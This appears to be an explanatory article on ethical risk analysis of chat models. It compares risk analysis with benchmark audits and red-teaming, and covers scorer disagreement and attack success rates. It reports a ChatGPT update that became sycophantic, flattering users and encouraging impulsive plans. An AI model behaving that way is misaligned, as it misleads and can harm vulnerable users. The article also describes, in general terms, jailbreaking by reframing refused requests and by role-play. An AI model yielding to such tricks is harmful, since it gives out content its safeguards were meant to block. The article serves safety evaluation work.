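# Ethical risk analysis of large language chat models: methods and categories of harm

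## What an ethical risk analysis of a chat model is

An ethical risk analysis of a chat model is a systematic study of what harms the model could cause, to whom, and how often. The analyst judges the model's behaviour against a stated ethical standard. A chat model is a large language model that its developer has trained to answer people in dialogue. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The best-known chat models are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

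The method comes from the risk assessments that engineers make of machines and medical devices. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, describe three stages, which are to find the events that could cause harm, judge how likely and how serious the harm is, and decide what to do about it. They apply these stages to the ethical harms of an imaginary talking teddy bear, which has a chatbot, cameras for eyes and a child-minding function that lets parents listen in. They find a medium risk that a child would believe the bear had feelings for her, and propose that the chatbot avoid sentences such as "I like you". They find a high risk that parents would come to rely on the child minder, and propose removing it. Winfield and Winkle call the process subjective, and point out that there are no agreed measures for psychological hazards such as misplaced trust.

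An ethical risk analysis often uses evidence from two other kinds of test. In a benchmark audit, a model answers a fixed set of prompts and the tester scores the answers by a fixed rule. In red-teaming, human or automated testers try to make the model misbehave.

Nobody writes a chat model's answers in advance, so an analyst has to observe how it answers and know what influences those answers. Studying the design alone works badly for a chat model, although the designers of a teddy bear can find many of its risks from the drawings.

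### How a chat model comes to answer as it does

Developers first collect and filter text from across the internet, then spend weeks or months on pre-training, which adjusts the model's numerical weights until it predicts that text well (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The model picks up its writers' habits along with the facts in the text. *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) showed this on a small scale. An automatic detector flagged 3.6% of the messages in a set of Twitter conversations as offensive. It flagged 4.1% of the replies from a small dialogue model trained on that set when the model drew its words at random, but only 0.2% when the same model searched for its most probable reply. The detector made mistakes, such as flagging the computing phrase "killing a process" as discriminatory,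 so the rates are rough. Still, the drop from 4.1% to 0.2% is large and comes only from changing how the software picks words.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI uses ratings to train ChatGPT. Developers first train the model on examples of ideal answers, then give it prompts, rate its responses, and update it to make highly rated responses more likely. The rating combines several signals, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights on these signals matter a great deal. In April 2025 the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, along with other changes, and the updated model became markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged their impulsive plans. The company's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone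 but had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

Refusals come from the same training. When developers reward a model for declining to explain how to build a bomb, it becomes likely to decline similar requests. This tendency is learned rather than based on a list of forbidden questions, and it can fail on requests that differ from the training examples. Many products add a separate filter to block harmful messages from the user or the model.

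The model then reaches the public inside a product. The operator, the company that runs the product, usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before every conversation. A bank and a dating service can use the same model and get quite different behaviour from it. The system prompt is also the quickest thing to change. When OpenAI wanted to tone down its sycophantic model, it first edited the system prompt on a Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the older model, which took about a day.

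Some products also have memory, which stores details from earlier conversations and supplies them to the model in later ones. Two people who type the same question may therefore get different answers. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Last, chance affects a model's replies. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature governs how often the draw departs from the most likely word. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each, at four temperatures. A language model acting as judge labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once in the twenty runs. Some of that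 variation is noise from the judge, and much larger commercial models may be more consistent. Still, refusals were least consistent where the line between harmful and harmless was unclear. Larsen counted a decision as stable if at least 16 of the 20 replies had the same label. All 15 requests about self-harm met that threshold, while 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text did not.

Testing each prompt once is likely to miss rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some question one time in twenty. A single test misses the failure 95% of the time, and ten independent tests all miss it about 60% of the time (0.95^10). The analyst needs 59 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Larsen recommends at most ten samples per prompt when results from several temperatures go into one verdict, but that number is for establishing a model's usual behavior, and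 detecting occasional failures takes many more.

### Harm, risk, severity and prevalence

A harm is a setback to the interests or rights of a person or group. Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner asks a chat model whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. The model says yes, and she takes it and bleeds. The bleeding is the harm, and the wrong answer is a hazard, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm. If she had checked with a pharmacist and not taken the ibuprofen, the answer would still have been a hazard, but it would not have harmed her. The person harmed may also be someone other than the user, such as when a man asks for help getting into his girlfriend's messages.

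A risk is a possible harm together with its likelihood and severity. If a model gives too short a cooking time for chicken, the risk is food poisoning. The size of that risk depends on how many cooks follow the recipe without checking the meat, how many of them fall ill, and how ill they get.

Severity is how bad the harm would be. A wrong closing time for a shop wastes someone's trip, whereas a wrong answer about stopping insulin can kill. Severity also depends on the person. Tips for a two-day fast do little harm to most readers but are dangerous to someone with an eating disorder, and the model often has no way to detect whether a user has one.

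Prevalence is the share of real conversations or users that show a harm or its warning sign. In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a study of the personal guidance people ask Claude for. Willison (2026) quotes its figures for sycophancy, which an automatic classifier found in 9% of guidance conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. Both figures measure the prevalence of a warning sign, and the classifier could not determine how many of the people in those conversations were harmed.

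The prevalence of a warning sign can depend on whether one counts conversations or users. Suppose 1,000 users have ten conversations each, and the sign appears in 50 of the 10,000 conversations. The prevalence by conversation is 0.5%. If the 50 conversations belong to 50 different people, the prevalence by user is 5%. If they belong to five people, the prevalence by user is also 0.5%, but the sign appears in every conversation those five people had.

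### A short history

People worried about the effects of conversing with machines long before the present models. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) recall Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the therapist program ELIZA in the 1960s. ELIZA matched patterns in what users typed, and its users knew this. Weizenbaum was disturbed to find that even brief exposure could cause what he called "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

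When programs began to learn conversation from data, researchers focused mostly on the data. Henderson and colleagues began the discussion in 2017 with the case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the company took offline after it posted racial slurs. Besides bias, they covered privacy, safety, inputs designed to confuse a model, systems that learn by trial and error, and the difficulty of reproducing results. In one experiment, they hid ten pairs of phrases, standing in for secrets, among 10,000 pairs of ordinary messages. A small model trained on the mixture produced the secret half of a pair almost every time someone typed the other half, unless the phrases used the same words as the ordinary messages. They also warned that a chatbot might make a depressed user worse, but they did not test this.

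*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) presented the first large taxonomy of harm, an ordered list of the kinds of harm to look for. *Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking* (Zhuo, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presented the first diagnosis of ChatGPT. *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (Hagendorff, 2024) reviewed 179 documents, grouped the issues in them into 19 topics, and ranked the topics by how much attention each received. Fairness came first by a wide margin. Risks from how people interact with a model, such as excessive trust or damage to mental well-being, came sixth.

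Since 2025, the emphasis has moved from the content of single replies to the effects of long conversations on users. The sycophantic ChatGPT update was a large part of the reason. Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the model, but some of the company's expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision. It had no launch test for sycophancy, and it acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier.

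The newer concern is interaction harms, which come from the exchange between user and model and need not show in any single reply. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue that validation and empathy can seem good in any one reply but, over many replies, reinforce the beliefs or habits that keep a vulnerable person unwell. They studied 810 conversations between chatbots and simulated users, which were language models instructed to play people with specific psychological vulnerabilities, and found that concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on. The simulated users were also instructed to try to make the chatbots fail, so the result shows that this increase can happen, but not how common it is among real people.

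### The steps in order, with an invented example

The calculations use an invented advice chatbot that holds 1 million conversations a day, a tenth of them, or 100,000, about health or relationships. For comparison, the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* reports from the Anthropic study that about 6% of one million Claude conversations sought personal advice. Of those, 27% were about health and wellness and 12% about relationships, or together roughly 2.3% of all conversations. The invented chatbot's share is about four times as high, which seems fair for a product that people open to get advice.

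An analysis of it would go through eight steps.

1. Choose the kind of examination. A fixed set of questions can compare two versions of the model, but only a study of real conversations can give a prevalence. The choice depends on what somebody has to decide.
2. Set the scope: which version of the product, with which system prompt, with memory on or off, in which languages and for which users. For the invented chatbot this might be the live product, with memory on, used by adults who ask about health or relationships.
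3. Choose the categories of harm to look for, including interaction harms.
4. Write the ethical standard. It has to state what an acceptable reply is when, for instance, a user asks whether to leave her husband and has told only her side. The analyst does this before reading any replies, since a standard written afterwards tends to drift towards whatever the model happened to say.
5. Gather conversations, and enough of them. A failure that occurs in one in 10,000 of the invented chatbot's health and relationship conversations happens ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. A random sample of 1,000 such conversations would contain no instance of it about 90% of the time.
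6. Judge the conversations against the standard, with human raters, with an automated judge (a language model that scores by written instructions) or with both, and check how far independent raters agree.
7. Weigh the findings by severity and frequency, and set them against the good the product does. Weidinger and colleagues declined to call their own work a full ethical evaluation for this reason: it covered risks and left out benefits.
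8. Decide whether to release the product, change it, restrict it or withdraw some part of it, as Winfield and Winkle did with the teddy bear's child minder.

Winfield and Winkle also expect the assessors to repeat the analysis throughout a product's life. Chat models change quickly. OpenAI made five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT within about a year of its launch, and any of them could have made an earlier analysis out of date.

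## How the analysis differs from benchmark audits and red-teaming

Benchmark audits, red-teaming and ethical risk analysis can all use the same prompts and automated judges. Some studies mix all three, such as the 2023 diagnosis of ChatGPT by Zhuo and colleagues. That study's results depended heavily on how the researchers asked their questions.

### An early diagnosis of ChatGPT

*Exploring AI Ethics of ChatGPT* (2023), a study by Zhuo and colleagues that was later retitled, starts by sorting 305,701 tweets into four themes. Bias is unfair treatment of groups of people. Robustness is how well the model keeps to its normal behaviour when a user words a request strangely or tries to trick it. Reliability is whether its statements are true, and toxicity is offensive or abusive language. For each theme, the researchers ran standard benchmarks on the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT. They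 then added their own small case studies because they found that existing benchmarks missed many of the ethical risks.

| Theme | Result | Result after a change in the request |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.5% toxic on a benchmark | 42 of 43 replies toxic (98%) when the model had to play a role |
| Robustness | 2 of 100 unsafe requests answered | 95 of the other 98 answered (97%) once the researchers reframed them |
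| Bias | 87% of 100 programs biased | 31% biased after a request to remove the bias |

For reliability, they checked 100 answers and found 24 of them false.

The two toxicity figures are compatible because 0.5% is the toxic share of replies to a set of benchmark prompts, while 98% is the toxic share of replies to one kind of trick. To estimate how much toxic text ChatGPT's users saw that winter, one would also need to know how often they used the trick. If they used it in one request in 1,000, the overall toxic share would be about 0.6%. If they used it in one request in ten, the share would be about 10%.

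One weakness of the study is that the researchers rated the replies themselves, knowing what they were looking for. Another is that the programming request itself invited discrimination, so the 87% may reflect bias in the model or simply its compliance with the request. The fall to 31% is more informative because it shows that the model could often remove the bias when asked, though it still failed in nearly a third of the programs.

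Some of the reference answers used to mark 24 replies as false are disputable. If five of them were wrong, the count would fall to 19. Even with perfect reference answers, a sample of 100 replies is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 33%.

Readers cannot check why a tweet was placed under one theme rather than another, because the details of the labelling were left to a later report. Tweets also over-represent failures that look striking in a screenshot. Someone who slowly comes to depend on a chatbot has little to post, and none of the four themes covers harm that builds up over a long conversation.

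In February 2023 the paper had the subtitle *A Diagnostic Analysis*. By the final version, in May, its title was *Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking*. Jailbreaking means wording a request to get around a model's refusals. Each title fits part of the work. Sorting public complaints into themes is a kind of diagnosis, running standard benchmarks is a benchmark audit, and getting 95 refused requests through by reframing them is red-teaming. A full ethical risk analysis would also have to estimate how often real users met these failures and how badly the failures hurt them.

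### The three practices compared

| | Benchmark audit | Red-teaming | Ethical risk analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How does this model score on a fixed test, next to other models or versions? | Can testers make the model misbehave, and how? | Whom does the product harm, how badly and how often? |
| Choice of inputs | The same prompts for every model | Whatever the testers think might cause a failure, changed as they learn | Conversations like those of real users, plus extra ones for rare and severe harms |
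| Standard | The test's own scoring rule | A content policy, or the testers' judgement | An ethical standard that the analyst states in advance |
| Unit judged | Usually a single reply | A successful attack and the weakness behind it | A conversation or a user, and the effects on people |
| Output | A score, grade or ranking | Examples of failures, with the steps to repeat them | Harms with their severity and frequency, for a decision about the product |
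| What a clean result shows | The model passed these prompts under this scorer | These testers found nothing in the time they had | The harms on the list are rarer than the sample could detect |

A request for a two-day fasting plan shows how the three methods differ. A benchmark audit gives every model the request in the same words, and the scorer might check whether the reply suggests seeing a doctor. A red-teamer might play a user with an eating disorder and keep rewording the request until the model gives a plan with no warning. A risk analyst wants to know how many of the people who ask for such plans have an eating disorder, what the model tells them and what they do next, but often has to rely on estimates.

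The last row of the table matters most in practice, because companies like to publish results that show no harm. Suppose an analyst reads a random sample of 1,000 of the invented advice chatbot's 100,000 daily conversations about health and relationships, and the chatbot doesn't encourage anyone in the sample to stop a prescribed medicine. The analyst can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 300 cases a day.

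A red team whose 1,000 attempts all fail cannot do this calculation, because its attempts are not a random sample. A company whose chatbot passes 1,000 benchmark prompts cannot do it either, because those prompts were hand-picked and may be much harder or easier than what users type.

### What a benchmark score measures

AILuminate is a benchmark for general-purpose chatbots developed by MLCommons, a nonprofit that builds standard tests for AI systems. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, from violent crimes to specialized advice. Developers can practise on half of the prompts. MLCommons keeps the other half secret and bases the official grade on them, which makes it hard to train a model for the test. The prompt writers posed as malicious or vulnerable users, some asking outright and others trying a simple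 trick such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A group of language models marks each reply as acceptable or not, and the chatbot receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

Each test consists of one prompt and one reply, so it cannot detect harms that develop over a long conversation. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues also write that they did not develop their list of hazards to assess the risk of actual harm.

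That caveat matters for the rule on health, legal, financial and election advice, under which raters check whether the advice comes with a disclaimer and ignore whether it is accurate. If a reply wrongly tells the woman on a blood thinner that she can take ibuprofen, but adds that she should check with a pharmacist, it passes, while a sound reply that names a safer painkiller without a disclaimer fails. Raters can apply the rule without medical training, but an analyst will learn very little from the grades about whether the chatbot's medical advice hurts people.

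The grades are also relative. On the results page for MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, an adversarial version of the test, "Very Good" means a product did somewhat better than a reference system. Three products reached that grade on ordinary safety and none reached "Excellent". These grades can help a company choose between suppliers, but they don't establish whether the reference system is safe enough for its own customers. MLCommons offers the main benchmark only in English and French, with Chinese and Hindi versions still in development.

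#### How much depends on the scorer

Two benchmarks that seem to test the same thing can give very different results. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five safety benchmarks whose categories all come from the usage policies of major AI companies. They separated each benchmark into its prompts and its scorer, which is the judge model with its instructions and scale. They had 13 open models answer every prompt once, then scored each answer with all five scorers, so any disagreement about an answer came from the scorers.

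On one set of prompts, the benchmark's own scorer marked about 97% of the replies unsafe, while the other four scorers marked 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same replies. The scorer at 97% counted almost anything that looked like an answer, whereas the one at 12% required specific harmful details. Neither definition is absurd, but a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which one the tester used.

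Changing the scorer generally moved the results more than changing the prompts did, though only for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive. The ranking of models was stable at both ends. One model was always among the three safest, and two that had been altered to stop them refusing were always among the four least safe. The middle of the ranking was less stable, and a model specialised for finance moved across nine of the thirteen places depending on the test. Buyers and regulators are most likely to need help with these middle-ranked models, since they don't need a benchmark to identify a model whose refusals have been removed.

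The benchmarks also agreed much more on some harms than on others. They ranked the models similarly for fraud, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 (1 means identical order). The correlation was 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning, and 0.29 for privacy. Scorers disagreed most about borderline replies, such as those that refuse a request but then explain the topic, or that discuss how a person might react to a privacy violation. Advice chatbots produce many replies like these. The four standard models in the study are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the exact numbers may not apply to larger models. The disagreement between scorers probably will, since it comes from how they define an unsafe reply.

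#### Whether the label fits

A benchmark can also measure something other than what its name suggests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that if two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other. This mostly held for benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge, but the correlations were often near zero and sometimes negative for benchmarks of bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content.

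Their clearest example is BBQ, which Zhuo and colleagues had used to test ChatGPT for bias. A typical BBQ question describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable", because the description doesn't include that information. A model that picks the man may be biased, or it may just be bad at recognizing when information is missing. Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A model can therefore improve its BBQ score by reasoning better, without becoming less biased. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a commercial model.

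The scoring method also affected the results. Benchmarks that used a language model as judge resembled each other more than benchmarks on the same subject did. "Bias" may cover several distinct things, so two good tests could each measure a different one, and Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Even if the benchmarks are well made, a good score for one kind of bias is poor evidence about another. Some labels did match what the tests measured. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, as the designers of tests for excessive refusal expected.

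Benchmarks outside safety have these faults too. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. They found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose the tasks and scored the answers. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that summarises the review, only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or using whatever material was easy to get.

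Leaving out the statistics can mislead readers even when everything else is sound. Suppose the old version of the invented chatbot gives 20 bad replies to 1,000 benchmark prompts and the new version gives 12. If the two versions were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least that big nearly one time in five, so the new version may not be the large improvement it appears to be.

Benchmarks remain the best way to check whether an update has made a model worse. The tester gives both versions the same prompts and grades their responses with the same scorer, so any bias in the scorer largely cancels out as long as the two versions write in a similar style.

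### What red-teaming finds

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to the war games of the early nineteenth-century Prussian army, in which officers moved red pieces for the enemy and blue pieces for themselves. Military red teams later took on the job of questioning plans before anyone acted on them. The paper criticizes AI companies for narrowing the practice to finding flaws in models they have already built. It recommends that a red team start work when someone first proposes a product, and ask whether the problem needs AI and whom the product might hurt. It also recommends that the team include lawyers, ethicists and subject experts, and examine the whole system as well as the model inside it.

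Microsoft's red-teaming partly resembles ethical risk analysis. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes how the company's red team starts from the damage a product could do and works backwards to how that damage might happen. One of the paper's eight lessons is that red-teaming is not safety benchmarking, since a benchmark can only cover harms that somebody has already thought of. To explore a newer harm, the team connected a language model to speech software and built an automated phone scammer, which showed that a model with weak safeguards could help to defraud people by voice.

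The team also poses as ordinary users, not just attackers. In one operation, testers held long conversations with a chatbot as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked of self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches a user like this than when an attacker deliberately elicits it. They add that most research on AI safety assumes an attacker. An ethical risk analysis has to start from ordinary users because they are most of the people a chatbot could hurt.

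When a red team finds a harmful reply, it usually does not know how likely the same prompt is to produce another one, or which other prompts would also produce one. Bullwinkel and colleagues list both unknowns among the reasons such harms are hard to measure. The finding proves that the failure can happen, which is enough for some purposes. If a chatbot has once given a suicidal user a method, the company should fix the problem without waiting to learn how often it happens.

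Red teams can also miss harms that depend on who the user is. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with those who do. Subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release, and the teams did little testing that started from the needs of particular users. Seventeen interviews cannot establish how common this is, but it fits the way many teams work, since a young engineer trying to trick a model into explaining a crime is unlikely to notice the problems a lonely widower might have with it.

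### What attack success rates measure

Red teams increasingly report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of these rates are meaningless. They say a fair comparison requires both rates to refer to the same kind of quantity and to measure it accurately.

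Researchers often break the first condition by allowing different numbers of tries. In one of the published studies that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a team reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival's. The team generated one reply per request with the rival's attack, but generated 392 with its own and counted only the most promising one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing how many patients survive two years on a new drug with how many survive three years on the old one. If a single try has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 independent tries will succeed (1 − 0.99^392).

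They then tested whether repetition alone could succeed. They sent 160 plain requests from an earlier study to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, anyone who claims that an attack works ought to compare it with sending the plain request the same number of times.

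That also applies to Zhuo and colleagues. ChatGPT had already refused the 98 requests that they reframed, and some of those might have succeeded if simply repeated. Repetition could hardly explain a jump from 2 successes to 97, so the reframing must have caused most of the increase, though the exact size of its effect is less certain.

The second condition can fail when requests labeled harmful are actually harmless, because a model then gets a bad score for answering them helpfully. The same set of 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

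It can also fail because of the judge. Let α be the true success rate. The judge correctly flags some share of the real successes, the true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly flags some share of the failures, the false positive rate (FPR). On average, the measured rate will be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two models. On the first model's replies, the judge flags 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second model's replies, it flags 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, and the models are equally safe, but the second looks much worse. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a real case in which other researchers found that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

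A test on many models can still show the direction of an effect. MLCommons ran its adversarial benchmark on 39 models, and none did as well under attack as on the ordinary safety test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports the same pattern for AILuminate, on which several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use but every model tested did worse under attack. But MLCommons warns that the judges in version 0.5 of the adversarial test make too many errors for high-stakes decisions. It seems safe to conclude that attacks weaken current safeguards, but it would be unwise to choose between two products because one lost a few points less.

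### Audits of company practices

The word "audit" can also refer more broadly to an examination of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check the leading AI developers' claims about safety and security. The experts would have access to confidential information, which could include the models' internals, records of decisions and interviews with staff. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and what the paper calls emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI. This last category overlaps with the concerns of an ethical risk analysis.

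Some researchers argue that testing a model is not enough to assess its risk, because risk also depends on how the company makes decisions and secures its computers. For example, OpenAI launched a sycophantic ChatGPT update on the basis of good test scores, despite the doubts of some expert testers. No benchmark could have revealed this weakness in how the company made launch decisions. An auditor who read the launch records and talked to the testers might have found it, and could have asked what the company does when experts have doubts about a model that scores well.

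Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Some of the group work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have a professional interest in such audits, but their comparison with financial accounts is reasonable, because investors do not accept a company's accounts on its word alone.

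An audit of this kind can support an ethical risk analysis by confirming facts that outsiders otherwise have to take on trust, such as which version of the model most users get or whether the company removed awkward conversations from a sample. It cannot replace the analysis, because a company may follow its own procedures and still run a chatbot that gives bad advice. Audit results also go out of date, sometimes within days, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings lapse when the facts behind them change.

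### Is the boundary artificial?

One could object that these distinctions are mostly theoretical, because ethical risk analyses also use benchmark prompts and red-team attacks. Ren, Cheon and Li describe the line between red-teaming, auditing and content moderation as increasingly blurred. Weilnhammer and colleagues call SIM-VAIL, the framework behind their 810 simulated conversations, red-teaming, although it studies harm to vulnerable users. If red teams did everything that Majumdar and colleagues ask of them, they would be doing much of an ethical risk analysis.

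The objection is right about the tools and the names, but the analysis still differs in its question and its sampling, which determine what anyone can conclude. If a tester poses as a jealous husband and the invented chatbot agrees after twenty turns that his wife is spying on him, a red team would report the failure and attach the conversation. The company might then make it one of 500 fixed scenarios that it runs after every update. If the chatbot fails 40 of them in March and 15 in June, that is good evidence of progress on those scenarios.

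Suppose an analyst applies the same judge, with the same instructions, to a random sample of 1,000 of the 100,000 daily health and relationship conversations. The judge finds 3 in which the chatbot feeds a user's unfounded suspicion, and human readers confirm them. That suggests about 300 such conversations a day, with a plausible range from about 60 to 870. The company could not have got this estimate from its fixed scenarios, because the test's designers picked situations in which they expected trouble. The chatbot failed 3% of those scenarios in June, but applying that rate to all 100,000 conversations, which would give 3,000, is not a valid way to estimate daily failures.

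The reply is weaker when the analyst cannot see real conversations, and outside researchers seldom can. Analysts without access have to write or simulate conversations that seem typical, so the line between typical and provocative depends on their judgement and good faith. They should state how they chose the conversations, and should not present the failure rate in them as the prevalence of failures in real use.

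### When to use which

The choice of method depends on the decision to be made. A company that wants to know whether an update is worse than the previous version should test both on a fixed benchmark with the same scorer. A buyer comparing chatbots can do the same, but should use at least two scorers and distrust small differences. If the buyer cares about one kind of harm, reading the failed replies in that category is a better guide than the overall grade.

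Red-teaming suits products that are new or whose failures, even if rare, could do severe damage. It is the quickest way to learn what can go wrong, especially when the testers include people who know the users. A team testing a chatbot for new mothers, for example, should include a midwife. Anyone who reports an attack success rate should also report the number of tries per request and the judge's accuracy on each model.

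Only an analysis of ordinary use can show how many people a product harms. Before launch, there are no real conversations to sample, but researchers can run field tests, in which people use the product over several sessions under partly controlled conditions while researchers observe what they do with it. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends using red-teaming to find failures and field testing to learn to what extent they occur in regular use. After launch, the analyst can sample real conversations if the operator allows it and protects users' privacy.

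An audit of a company's practices is the right way to decide whether to believe its account of its own safety work, and more model tests will not help much with that.

Most products need more than one of these methods, and the order matters. The company behind the invented chatbot could sensibly start with a few days of red-teaming by people who know about health and relationship advice. The failures they find would show the analyst what to look for in a random sample of conversations. Those that prove common or severe could then go into a fixed test, which the company runs before every update. If the company started with a ready-made benchmark instead, it would get a score sooner, but it might spend months improving replies to questions that its users never ask.

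## Setting the scope and choosing a list of harms

An analyst who has chosen to study ordinary use still has to decide what exactly to study and which harms to look for. Both decisions limit what the analyst can find. For example, an analyst who studies the invented advice chatbot with memory switched off cannot find any harm that memory causes.

### The scope

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) advises assessors to begin by writing down what the application does, which model and version it uses, which interface they will test it through, and settings such as temperature. For the invented chatbot, the first line might be "a phone app that answers adults' questions about health and relationships and remembers earlier conversations". Assessors can refine the description as they learn how people use the product.

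The biggest choice is whether to test the bare model or the whole product. Developers can usually reach the bare model through a programming interface, which makes it easy to test, but the public never uses it directly. In the invented chatbot, the system prompt might tell the model to suggest seeing a doctor, a filter might block replies about suicide methods, and the memory feature might bring up a quarrel the user mentioned last month. A test of the bare model would report failures that the filter stops and miss failures that memory causes. A company that sells its model to other businesses has good reason to test the bare model, since it cannot know what system prompts its customers will write. The company behind the invented chatbot should test the product, and test the bare model only to find out which part caused a failure.

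The analyst should also record the dates of the study, the model version and the full text of the system prompt. If the company rewrites the system prompt during the study, the conversations from before and after the change are samples of two different products, and the analyst should compare them before pooling them. Companies often try a new version on a small share of users first, so two conversations from the same afternoon can come from different versions.

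A chatbot rarely reaches only its intended users. The hypothetical chatbot is meant for adults, but teenagers will use it too. If they account for 2% of its 100,000 daily conversations about health and relationships, that is 2,000 conversations a day. An analyst may have good reasons to study only adults, but should then say that the findings do not cover teenagers' conversations. Derczynski and colleagues suggest asking what users expect from the product, what they will type into it, what they will do with the answers, and who is liable if an answer is wrong.

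A chat model can also harm people who take no part in the conversation. Derczynski and colleagues list five groups at risk: the companies that provide a model, the developers who work with it, the people who read its text, those who publish the text, and those the text describes. They consider the last group particularly vulnerable because its members have no say in what the model writes and may not know the text exists.

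For an advice chatbot, this group is large. If relationships make up the same share of the invented chatbot's conversations as in the Anthropic study of Claude, about 31,000 of the 100,000 are about a partner, relative or friend. Nearly all of these conversations involve an absent person who cannot correct the user's account. Health questions can also involve absent people, such as a child whose father asks how much paracetamol to give.

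### Three layers of evidence

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety tests into three layers by what the tests examine. The capability layer covers the AI system and its parts, including its outputs and training data. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system and what happens to them. The systemic impact layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment.

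The idea of examining a system as a whole comes from safety engineering. Engineers used to examine each part separately and add up the results. That method works badly when people and software interact in many ways, because a part that works as designed can still contribute to an accident.

In their misinformation example, a capability test measures how often a system produces false statements. Whether a false statement misleads anyone depends on who reads it and why. Any damage to public knowledge depends on the wider society, including whether there are fact-checkers and trusted sources.

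The same steps apply to a medical error. Viruses cause colds, so antibiotics do not work against them. Suppose that 2,000 people a day ask the invented chatbot about a cold and it wrongly recommends antibiotics to 2% of them, or 40 people. A capability test could find that 2%, but researchers would have to study the 40 people to learn what they do next. Perhaps 30 ignore the advice and 10 ask a doctor for antibiotics.

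If the doctors agree, the unnecessary treatment helps bacteria become resistant, and people who have never used the app may get infections that are harder to treat. Ten requests a day would be far too few to show up in a country's figures. If dozens of products used the same model and repeated its error, the combined effect might matter, but a study of any one product would find almost no effect.

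Researchers can work on all three layers at once, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. When a red-teamer tries to get a scam letter out of a model, the result shows both what the model can write and how much effort a criminal would need.

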